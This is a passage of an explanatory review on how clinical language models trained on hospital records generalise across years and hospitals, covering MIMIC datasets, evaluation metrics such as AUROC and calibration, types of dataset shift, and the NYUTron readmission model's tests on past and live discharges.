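# How clinical language models generalise across hospitals and years, and what tests on fixed patient records miss

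## Clinical language models, patient records and how models are tested

A clinical language model is a language model trained or adapted on medical text, or a general-purpose language model applied to it. Hospitals and researchers use these models to predict what will happen to a patient, extract facts from notes and summarise long files. The text comes from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital file on each patient. Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of these models comes from fixed sets of records copied from a hospital's systems years ago. A hospital that adopts a model will use it on new patients, and the model will often come from a different hospital. Whether its accuracy holds up depends on how staff produce records, what kind of model it is and how its developers tested it.

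### What a patient record holds

One hospital stay can serve as an example throughout. It comes from MIMIC-IV, a research dataset of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) charts the whole stay. The patient entered intensive care after a cardiac arrest, moved to a general ward, had an operation, returned to intensive care as planned, and eventually went home.

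Many people wrote in this patient's record. Doctors ordered scans, drugs and meals, and the ordering system stamped each order with a date and time. On the fifth day the patient had two active prescriptions for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A prescription is only a request. Evidence that the patient received the drug is in a separate table, which gains a row when a nurse scans the barcodes on the wristband and the drug. The laboratory added test results. Bedside staff in intensive care charted heart rate, temperature and infusions, and each entry records both when the measurement applied and when a staff member validated it. Reconstructing what a doctor could have known at a given moment requires both times.

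Hospitals have had structured forms for decades, but clinicians still write free-text notes to communicate with one another and set out plans of care, as Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) point out in *MIMIC-IV-Note*. The longest is usually the discharge summary, which covers the patient's presenting complaint, medical history, course of stay, examinations and final diagnoses. After clinicians sign the notes, trained coders read them and assign up to 39 International Classification of Diseases diagnosis codes per stay for billing. These codes do not exist during the stay, so a test that gives them to a model as if they did has temporal leakage.

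The people who created these records were not collecting data for research. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) attributes part of what notes contain to institutional culture, billing practices and the habits of individual clinicians. The same patient, with the same illness and treatment, would have left a different record in another hospital, or in the same hospital a few years earlier. For example, Beth Israel Deaconess introduced its barcode system between 2014 and 2016.

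### Three families of model

Suppose the hospital wants to estimate, on the day this patient goes home, the chance of an unplanned return within 30 days. Developers usually build a model for such a task in two stages. In pretraining, they hide parts of a very large body of data and adjust the model until it predicts the hidden parts well, so no doctor has to label the data. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on labelled examples of one task, such as several thousand old discharge summaries, each marked with whether the patient came back.

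An encoder model converts a note into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts those numbers into a risk, such as 12%. ClinicalBERT, which adapts Google's BERT encoder to clinical notes, is the standard example. The review *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) reports that ClinicalBERT predicted readmission better than conventional methods. *A large language model for electronic health records* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced GatorTron, a far larger clinical-notes model from the University of Florida.

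A generative model produces text. For the cardiac arrest patient, it could condense the file into a letter for the family doctor or answer a question about whether the heparin should continue. Users often steer it with written instructions alone, without fine-tuning. They can also ask it for a risk of readmission, but the percentage it writes may not match the real frequency of readmission, so it needs to be checked.

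An EHR foundation model takes as input a patient's sequence of coded events, such as admissions, blood tests, drugs, procedures and transfers, each with its time. It takes no free text. Pretraining typically teaches the model to predict later events from earlier ones. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) examined how well one such model adapts when several centres share it.

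The boundaries between types of model are loosening, and *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* describes a system that takes codes and notes together. The distinction still matters, because a finding about one type is at best weak evidence about the others. If a hospital changes its note template, the input to an encoder changes for every patient, while the input to a coded-event model may not change at all. If the hospital changes its coding system, the coded-event model's input changes and the encoder's may not.

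### How a fixed research dataset comes about

MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, and every version comes from the same Boston hospital, which prepares the data with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) built version 3.1 of the current dataset, *MIMIC-IV*, from the records of all patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. They rearranged the tables for research but deliberately left the data uncleaned, so implausible values remain. The dataset covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays. It leaves out patients who passed through neither unit, such as those who came in only for a planned operation, which tilts the data towards acute illness.

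The team then had to remove anything that could identify a patient. US privacy law lists 18 kinds of identifier. Hand-written rules and a neural network each search the notes for them, and three underscores replace anything either one flags. The team also shifted all of each patient's dates by a single random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. Four hours between a patient's blood tests remain four hours, but two patients who both seem to arrive in 2130 may have arrived a decade apart. The only remaining information about the true date is a three-year window, such as 2011–2013.

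Besides removing names, the team cut the social history and discharge instructions from every discharge summary because those sections carried a higher risk of re-identification and, in its view, had little medical relevance. This seems likely to make readmission harder to predict, since whether a cardiac arrest survivor lives alone plausibly affects whether that person returns to hospital. The dataset has 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, but none of the daily progress notes that doctors write during a stay. This is partly why researchers still use the previous version, MIMIC-III, although its records end in 2012. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), an experiment on how machine-written text in notes affects later summaries, ran 2026 models on 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, which has both progress notes and discharge summaries.

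Researchers depend on these datasets largely because few others exist. Removing identifiers from clinical text is expensive, and few hospitals have done it for outsiders. MIMIC is open to anyone who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement. *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV* (Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,150 publications on MIMIC-IV from 2021 to 2024 alone. The scarcity of shared clinical text also affects how models are built. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* reviewed 84 models built on clinical text, coded records or both. Developers had trained most of them on small, narrow clinical datasets such as MIMIC-III or on public biomedical text, and had evaluated them on tasks that reveal little about their usefulness to a health system.

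Developers of general models seldom publish their training data, and a popular dataset that has circulated for a decade may well be in it. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) acknowledges that two OpenAI models it used, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, may have trained on MIMIC-III or on works derived from it. If so, part of a good score could come from memorisation.

### What the scores mean

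The most common score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. For example, a model gives risks of 30% and 10% to two patients who came back to hospital, and 20% and 5% to two who did not. There are four ways to pair a patient who returned with one who did not. The model ranks three of the pairs correctly and gets only the 10% and 20% pair wrong, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so dividing them all by 100 would not change it.

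To act on a risk, a hospital must choose a threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a case that has nothing to do with text but shows the arithmetic well. The model, ADNEX, estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10% it sorted 894 women like this:

| | Malignant | Benign |
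|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 414 | 164 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 414 of 578, or 72%. Precision depends heavily on how common the outcome is, and almost half the women in this group had cancer. If only 5% of patients had the outcome, which is about the rate of readmission after surgery, a model with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms among patients without the outcome would correctly flag about 48 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 339. Its precision would fall to 12%, although its AUROC could stay the same. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve also change with the frequency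 of the outcome, so comparing them between hospitals is risky.

Using a 10% threshold also means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Net benefit accounts for this by subtracting one ninth of the proportion of false positives from the proportion of true positives. ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for giving all 894 women the more extensive surgery. At this threshold, the model is therefore only slightly better than using no model, despite an AUROC of 0.91.

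Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a model assigns 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the outcome. Statisticians summarise it by fitting a line on the scale of log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

Ideally, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk overall, and a slope below 1 means that its risks are too extreme. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a regression model for coronary artery disease that was developed at 18 European and American centres. When other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63. With an intercept of −1.04 and the slope held at 1, as is usual when measuring the overall level of risk, the real risk is 26% when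 the model predicts 50%. With a slope of 0.63 and no error in the overall level, the real risk would be 71% when the model predicts 80%, and 14% when it predicts 5%.

Poor calibration can cause harm that the AUROC does not reflect. The same article compares two British equations for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, neither of which uses text. Their AUROCs were similar, at 0.771 and 0.776, but at the usual 20% threshold the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the second, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

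A hospital can also use the formula to correct new predictions, after estimating *a* and *b* from local patients. This takes little computation and far less data than retraining. As long as *b* is positive, however, recalibration does not change the order of the patients, so a model that ranks patients badly at a new hospital will still rank them badly afterwards.

### The ladder of tests

A clinical model's test score means little unless we know which patients it was tested on. Tests of these models can be roughly ordered by how close they come to live use.

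The least demanding test is the random split, in which researchers shuffle one dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. The test patients come from the same hospital and years as the training patients, and their notes follow the same documentation habits. Successive notes about one patient often repeat each other, so Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, recommend keeping all of a patient's notes on one side of the split.

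In a temporal split, the test patients come from a period after the training data end. MIMIC-IV allows only a coarse split by three-year windows, because its date shifts hide the exact order of admissions. Many researchers don't use a temporal split even when their data allow one. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviewed ten machine-learning studies on a Chinese dataset of children in intensive care and found that none had used a temporal split and only three had reported calibration.

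External validation tests the model on records from a hospital or health system that supplied no training data. Statisticians often count a later period at the same hospital as external too, so a paper that reports external validation may not have tested the model at another hospital. All the tests described so far use past records, which were complete before the model ran.

In silent deployment, the model runs on live records as staff fill them in, but clinicians do not see its output. Late laboratory results, unsigned notes and broken data feeds affect the score as they would in real use. Silent deployment does not test how clinicians would respond to the output, and their response can matter as much as accuracy.

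Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, compared models that, again, do not use text. They took 19,331 surgical admissions at a Los Angeles hospital, of which 969 led to an emergency readmission within 30 days, and simulated a clinician who could see eight patients every Monday. LACE, an established readmission score, had an AUROC of 0.737, and a regression model without laboratory values had 0.728. Yet the clinician saw 91 of the patients who were later readmitted when using LACE, and 155 when using the regression model. The regression model gave a risk from the end of surgery onwards, whereas staff can calculate LACE only on the day of discharge, so a clinician using LACE could never select a patient who went home on a Tuesday.

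The strongest and most direct test is a trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to a group with the model or a group without it and compare what happens to the patients. Few studies are trials. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) surveyed 46 papers on language processing in emergency departments and found that 24 used past records, 21 used simulated or synthetic data, and one collected data alongside live care. None reported deployment in an emergency department. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites two systematic reviews of large language models in medicine more widely. In the first, 5% of 519 evaluations published up to early 2024 used data from real patient care. In the second, 19 of 4,609 studies published up to late 2025 were prospective randomised trials on real-world data.

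## Why accuracy can change with the year and the hospital

A test on past records predicts live performance only if the new patients, and the records staff write about them, resemble those in the test. Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. Some shifts do no harm, others make the predicted risks less accurate without affecting how well the model ranks patients by risk, and a few damage both.

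### What can change

Let X stand for what the model receives about a patient, such as a discharge summary, and Y for the outcome, such as an unplanned return within 30 days. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of record and outcome, and it factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

A risk model is trained to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given a patient's record X. Researchers name shifts in the data between hospitals or years according to which part of the joint distribution of X and Y changes and which part stays fixed.

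In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. The hospital might admit older patients, or adopt a note template that rearranges the same information. A record still implies the same risk, but the model receives more records of a kind that was rare in its training data.

In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. Readmissions might fall from 11% to 5% while the patients who return have the same sort of notes as before. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) must then change too, so every record now implies a lower risk.

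In concept shift, the probability of an outcome given a patient's record, P(Y | X), changes even though the records look the same. For example, after a new treatment is introduced, a patient can have a different chance of readmission from an earlier patient with an identical discharge summary.

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, add the case where the outcome rate stays the same but the same illness produces different data, for example because a hospital bought new scanners. They also argue that in healthcare several parts of the data distribution usually change at once. Suppose a new template prints "no shortness of breath" in every note unless the doctor deletes it. P(X) changes because the phrase appears in more notes. P(Y | X) also changes because the phrase no longer means that anyone asked about breathing. A model that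 had learned to lower the risk when the phrase appears will underestimate the risk for breathless patients whose doctors did not delete it.

### One readmission flag at two hospitals

Suppose a readmission flag catches 80% of the patients who will return and wrongly flags 40% of those who won't. The table shows the results for 1,000 discharges at a hospital where 11% of patients return and 1,000 at one where 5% do.

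| | 11% return | 5% return |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who return | 110 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 88 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 356 | 380 |
| Precision | 19.8% | 9.5% |

A nurse who phones every flagged patient makes about five calls for each true case at the first hospital and more than ten at the second. If P(X | Y) is the same at both hospitals, the AUROC is also the same, because recall and the false alarm rate are then equal at every threshold.

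The predicted risks do become wrong, and Bayes' rule gives the exact correction. The odds of readmission are 0.11/0.89 at the first hospital and 0.05/0.95 at the second, so the correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.43. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has a true risk of about 15%. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 0.85 for every patient, which is the recalibration formula with an intercept of −0.85 and a slope of 1. Pure label shift is therefore easy to correct once a hospital knows its own readmission rate.

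The AUROC can also be lower at a new hospital only because its patients are more alike, even when nothing is wrong with the model. For example, a model might sort patients into a group with a 5% risk and a group with a 25% risk, with both figures exactly right everywhere. Where half the patients belong to each group, the AUROC is 0.70. At a referral centre where 90% belong to the high-risk group, it is 0.55, because most patients have the same score.

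### Tests that someone chose to order

Hospital staff decide what goes into X, which we have so far taken as given. Much of the blood work for the cardiac arrest patient in the Boston dataset would have been routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how hospitals usually collect routine samples in the early morning, three or four hours before the ward round. A mid-afternoon sample more often means that somebody was worried. Statisticians use the term informative missingness when whether a value is present, and when staff recorded it, reveals something about the patient.

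Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at three affiliated hospitals. Severely ill patients, in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in the first class, and drug orders on 6.85 times as many. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined how care processes such as test ordering affect the value of 272 types of laboratory test for predicting survival three years later. They used data on all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. According to the circadian review, the hour at which a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does.

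Researchers can mistake these habits for biology. Glucose readings from critically ill patients seemed to follow a daily rhythm, and researchers first attributed it to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the rhythm to staff sampling sicker patients more often.

The timing of an order is useful to a model, but what it indicates depends on local custom. If a hospital adds a test to the standard bundle for every admission, an order for that test no longer indicates concern, and a model trained on the old pattern may predict a higher risk for everyone. Free text probably has the same problem, because the length of a note, the number of notes in a day and the decision to record a normal finding all depend partly on the patient and partly on what the ward expects.

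### Learning the hospital instead of the illness

A model can also use the hospital itself as a predictor. The clearest example is from chest X-rays, not text. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

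A test added during peer review ignored the images and gave each patient the pneumonia rate of the hospital that took the X-ray. This rule had an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, because about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without. A neural network could easily use the same shortcut, since one trained to recognise the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals. The network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

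To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise, but the experiment isolates the effect of the rate difference well. It also shows why a model that uses the shortcut scores well on a random split, where the test patients come from the training hospitals and the shortcut still works.

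Clinical notes contain many similar clues. Removing identifiers deletes the hospital's name but leaves its headings, abbreviations and stock phrases. Within one hospital, the style of a note can show which department it came from, and the department often predicts the outcome better than any single symptom.

### How often shift does damage

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes dataset shift as an ordinary hazard of medicine that hospitals should plan for. Its main example is a sepsis alert that does not read notes, made by the record vendor Epic Systems. The pandemic changed the patient population, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the alert began giving false alarms. The University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April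 2020.

Finlayson and colleagues sort less dramatic causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour, including clinicians' reactions to the model itself. They give the evidence in a supplement to their letter. When US insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the diagnosis codes, one in six diagnostic categories changed in frequency by more than 20% at once, in claims for more than 18 million adults. After new billing rules for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately and the reported death rate among patients with sepsis fell, although the patients had hardly changed. Such changes would affect the labels of even a model that reads only notes, if developers had used the codes to define the outcome.

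These examples show that harmful shift happens in many ways, but they give little evidence of how often, because they were chosen for the letter as failures. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, by Ji, Alaa and Sontag, uses a stricter definition, under which a prediction task has shifted only if a model built on older data is no longer the best one for that task. By that standard, a hospital's data can change a great deal without any need for a new model.

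Real changes also tend to happen together, which makes it hard to tell which one lowered a model's accuracy. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026) trained a simple word-frequency model to predict which of six kinds of decision a psychiatrist would record. They trained it on 447 referrals to child psychiatry at a Turkish university hospital from 2013 to 2019, then tested it unchanged on 209 referrals from 2022 to 2025. Its AUROC for psychosocial management was 0.532, close to guessing, but it kept some predictive value for other decisions. The mix of referring departments and the frequency of several decisions had both changed between the two periods. With 209 patients and no records from 2020 or 2021, nobody can tell which change mattered most.

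### Which relations should stay stable

Adarsh Subbaswamy and Suchi Saria, who also co-wrote the letter, had already argued in *From development to deployment* (2020) that a model relying on unstable, non-causal relations will fail when policy changes. They said developers should work out in advance which relations a change of hospital or policy could disturb, and keep the model from relying on them.

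Butler and colleagues apply this reasoning to a forecast of severe dementia within two years. One clinic prescribes the drug donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there is a strong sign that severe dementia is near. Another prescribes it at the first signs. A model trained at the first clinic will overestimate the risk for patients taking donepezil at the second and frighten them unnecessarily. A blood or spinal-fluid marker of the disease process should mean much the same at both clinics, so the cautious design uses the marker and leaves out the drug.

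In their readmission example, severe asthma and severe heart failure are unrelated in the general population, but both lead to admission. Take 1,000 people, of whom 200 have severe heart failure and 100 have severe asthma, with 20 having both. A hospital that admits only people with at least one of the conditions has 280 patients. All 180 without asthma have severe heart failure, compared with 20 of the 100 with asthma, so a model trained there will learn that asthma protects against heart failure. This is false at a hospital that admits everybody, where the rate of heart failure is 20% in both groups. Developers can correct for this by giving more weight to kinds of patient who are seldom admitted, but they need data on people the hospital turned away, which a dataset of hospital stays such as MIMIC-IV does not contain.

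Relations between a disease and its direct biological effects should last. Those involving orders, prescriptions, codes and admission decisions are less dependable. Readmission doesn't fit neatly into either group because it is partly a matter of policy and depends on free beds, home nursing and how readily the emergency department admits patients. The less dependable information is also harder to remove from text than from a table. A developer can drop the donepezil column from a table, but a discharge summary may mention the drug, the memory clinic and the date of the next prescription review in three different sentences.

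### Does leaving out unstable information help?

Evidence from ordinary prediction tasks goes against the advice to use only causes of the outcome as inputs, at least in its simple form. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education and other fields. On all 16 tasks, models that used every available input were more accurate than models restricted to causes of the outcome, in both the original setting and the new one. The restricted models did not lose less accuracy in the new setting either.

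Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute such results to hidden confounding, meaning unmeasured factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome and vary from place to place. Poverty would be an example in a hospital. Missed appointments may not cause readmission, but they can be a sign of unrecorded circumstances that do.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines when causal knowledge helps in linear regression with plentiful data from the old setting and a few labelled cases from the new one. Causal knowledge gives a short list of candidate models, each using a different set of inputs that might be stable, and the local cases are used to choose the best. If Δ is the gap in prediction error between the best candidate and its rivals in the new setting,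 the number of local cases needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ, so halving the gap doubles the number. With fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably exploit the list. Large shifts create large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the new hospital is very different and has some labelled patients of its own. For a small shift, training on all the data without causal knowledge is hard to beat. The proofs cover linear models, so applying them to language models is an extrapolation.

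### Training a model to ignore the hospital

A developer who cannot list the unstable inputs might try to train the model to discard whatever reveals the hospital. Zhang and Li (2026) did this with coded event sequences, not notes, in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*. They assume that a record depends on the patient's physiology and on local practice, while the outcome depends on physiology alone. Their model turns each record into a list of numbers, called its representation, and is trained towards three goals. The representation should predict the outcome, a second network trained to identify the hospital from the representation should fail, and the best simple predictor built on the representation should be the same at every hospital.

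One study trained models of about 40 million parameters each on records from three hospital systems and tested them on records from a fourth. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours. Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies.

| Training method | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, fourth hospital | Calibration error, fourth hospital | Hospital correctly named |
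|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 | 78.4% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 | 72.1% |
| Practice-invariant training | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 | 39.7% |

With ordinary training, AUROC fell by 0.046 in the move to the fourth hospital, and the new method recovered half of that loss. AUROC was 0.831 without the hospital-naming network and 0.834 without the shared-predictor goal, so both parts contributed.

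This evidence is encouraging but limited. Zhang and Li tested on a single outside hospital, do not name any of the four hospitals, and give neither confidence intervals nor separate results for the three tasks. The assumption that practice never affects the outcome is also doubtful for readmission. In addition, the network that identifies the hospital works on all patients together, whatever their outcome. If one hospital has far more deaths than another, a representation that predicts death well must therefore contain some information about the hospital, and suppressing that information can reduce accuracy. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* raises the related objection that patients' characteristics often cause the outcome, and that forcing a model to be independent of them is then undesirable. For example, if one hospital's patients are older, the model should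 still be able to use their age.

The masked pretraining result is a reason to doubt that training on enough data will, by itself, make a model generalise well. Local habits help a model predict the hidden parts of a record, which may be why the hospital could be identified most often from this method's representations. Wider data should help most with covariate shift, when a new hospital's patients or phrases are unfamiliar to a model trained at one site but appear somewhere in the larger collection. It can also weaken shortcuts if the collection includes hospitals with different habits and those habits do not track the outcome. Otherwise, pooling can add a shortcut, as in the X-ray experiment, where a model trained on two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates learned one that it could not have learned from either hospital alone. However much older data a model is trained on, it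 still needs recent local records to account for next year's treatments or a new hospital's readmission rate.

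## One hospital system's models under four kinds of test

NYU Langone Health runs four hospitals and about 350 outpatient sites in New York. Since 2023 its researchers have published a series of language models trained on its notes. Between them, the models have been tested on a random split, on later notes, at other hospitals and on live discharges. The main task is to predict from a note whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Because the task and much of the data stay the same, these scores are easier to compare than scores from unrelated studies.

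### NYUTron on past and live discharges

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, introduced NYUTron, an encoder with 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes it far smaller than current language models. The team pretrained it on 7.25 million notes that staff at the four hospitals had written about 387,144 patients. They then fine-tuned it on discharge notes, each labelled by whether the patient had a new admission note within 30 days. NYUTron accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it received only roughly the first 400 words of a long note.

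| Test | Notes | Patients who returned | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, notes up to May 2021 | 45,283 | 10.7% | 0.841 |
| Temporal split, June to December 2021 | 53,916 | 11.2% | 0.802 |
| Live discharges, January to April 2022 | 29,286 | 11.2% | 0.787 |

The share of patients who returned barely moved, so label shift does not explain the falling scores.

Part of the first drop probably comes from an advantage that the random split gave the model. The pretraining text ran to May 2020 and included most of the labelled notes, so the team had already pretrained NYUTron on many of the notes in the random test set, while the notes from late 2021 were new. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, measured the effect on the same pretrained model, using admission notes. They hid each word in turn and computed the perplexity, roughly the number of equally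 likely words the model is choosing among. The median was between 2.1 and 2.4 at the four hospitals on the random split, and about 3.0 on notes from late 2021.

Many patients also had notes on both sides of the random split. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for the same data that work out to 1.35 notes per patient in the training set and 1.06 in the random test set. The two figures would be about equal if the team had divided patients instead of notes. Changes in patients and in how staff write must also account for some of the drop, but the published results do not separate these causes. The drop was larger for language models than for a conventional model built on the four items of the LACE score, as one would expect if familiar text gave the language models part of their advantage.

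The second drop, from 0.802 to 0.787, is small. With 3,271 readmissions in the live run, sampling error alone could move the AUROC by about 0.01 either way. The team had also used the temporal split to choose which fine-tuned version to deploy, so 0.802 slightly overstates the model's performance. The median on that split was 0.799 over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

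The live score probably held up well because the model's input was nearly the same document as in the tests on past records. A discharge summary is finished when the doctor signs it, and the hospital's software sent it to NYUTron at that moment.

### What the live run could not show

The team set the warning threshold at a predicted risk of 7%, which caught more than 80% of readmissions in the validation data. In live use, the model caught 2,692 of the 3,271 patients who were readmitted, a recall of 82.3%. Its precision was 20.6%, so it flagged about 13,000 people, or 45% of everyone who went home.

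NYUTron had done far better in an earlier comparison with doctors. Six doctors, five of them from neurosurgery, read 20 discharge summaries from the random split and predicted which patients would return. At the same 7% threshold, NYUTron caught nine of the 11 patients who returned and wrongly flagged one of the nine who did not. The median doctor also had one false alarm but caught only half of the returning patients. On live discharges, the model wrongly flagged about 40% of the patients who did not return. The comparison included only nine such patients, too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and more than half of its 20 patients had returned, compared with one in nine in ordinary use.

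Recall and precision also depend on what counts as a readmission, and the label here covers every return, including planned ones. After the run, doctors reviewed 100 readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted. They judged 61 to be unplanned and 27 to be preventable. The model's average risk was 82% for the planned returns and 32% for the unplanned ones, so it gave higher risks to patients the hospital already expected back. If 27% of all the readmissions it correctly predicted were preventable, about one flagged patient in 18 would have had a preventable return. This estimate is rough because the team picked the cases with the highest and lowest risks in five large departments.

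Jiang and colleagues call the live run a single-arm, non-interventional trial. It had no comparison group and no planned response to a warning, so it could not show whether NYUTron prevents readmissions. It is also unclear whether doctors saw the predictions during the trial. The paper describes software that stored each prediction and generated an email to the doctor who had signed the note. If doctors received those emails, some may have arranged extra care, and a patient who avoided readmission as a result would count as a false alarm. The team also divided all predicted risks by the largest one before plotting them against the observed rates, so the calibration curve can't confirm that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% were readmitted.

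### Departments, months and patients

NYUTron's AUROC varied more between specialties within NYU Langone than it fell from the random split to live use. On the temporal split, it was 0.901 for neurology, 0.680 for general internal medicine and 0.638 for cancer patients under internal medicine. A hospital that admits mostly internal medicine patients could therefore see an overall score well below 0.80 without any change in how staff write notes or treat patients. Scores also fell with each decade of patient age above 40.

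Performance varied little by month. The team suspected that July would be the worst month, because new doctors start their training then and write differently from those they replace. July had the second-lowest average and the widest spread between years. The averages cover 2013 to 2021, which mostly overlaps the period the training data came from, and the team treats the link to new doctors as speculation.

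### From Manhattan to Brooklyn and Boston

The NYUTron team tested how well their approach generalises between Tisch Hospital in Manhattan and NYU Langone's hospital in Brooklyn. Eric Oermann, who led the work, said in a *Healthcare Innovation* Q&A that they chose these two because they are the system's largest hospitals and their doctors differ considerably. The team pretrained one model on Manhattan notes, one on Brooklyn notes and one on notes from all four hospitals. They fine-tuned each on readmission labels from Manhattan or Brooklyn, and tested every version at both.

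Pretraining on all four hospitals gave the best results at both sites. Training on labelled notes from the test hospital gave better results than training on notes from the other one, whichever pretraining was used. This was true in Brooklyn even though it had only 113,275 labelled notes and Manhattan had 296,519. But both hospitals belong to one organisation, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the models would perform at a hospital with different software and management.

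After fine-tuning on 1,000 NYU notes, NYUTron outperformed GatorTron, the University of Florida's model. After fine-tuning on the full set, GatorTron had a median AUROC of 0.801 and NYUTron 0.799. This suggests that, with enough local labels, pretraining on other hospitals' notes made no difference.

The team then fine-tuned NYUTron on samples of different sizes drawn from 52,726 discharge notes in MIMIC-III, a dataset from Boston. They did the same with BioClinicalBERT, a model of the same size whose pretraining text included MIMIC notes.

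| Boston notes used for fine-tuning | NYUTron | BioClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.572 | 0.536 |
| 10,000 | 0.656 | 0.591 |
| 42,180 | 0.670 | 0.632 |

The New York model did better than the one pretrained on Boston notes. But its score of 0.670 is 13 points below its score on later notes in New York. The test is also not external validation in the strict sense, because Boston supplied the labels for fine-tuning. It shows that another hospital can adapt NYUTron, but not how the model would do there unadapted.

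### ClinicLLM and three attempts at repair

Rahman and colleagues looked more closely at where the approach fails. Their model, ClinicLLM, is NYUTron's pretrained network fine-tuned to predict readmission from the doctor's admission note. Using this note allows an earlier warning but leaves out everything that happens during the stay. ClinicLLM's AUROC was 0.769 on a random split and 0.736 on notes about new patients from July to December 2021.

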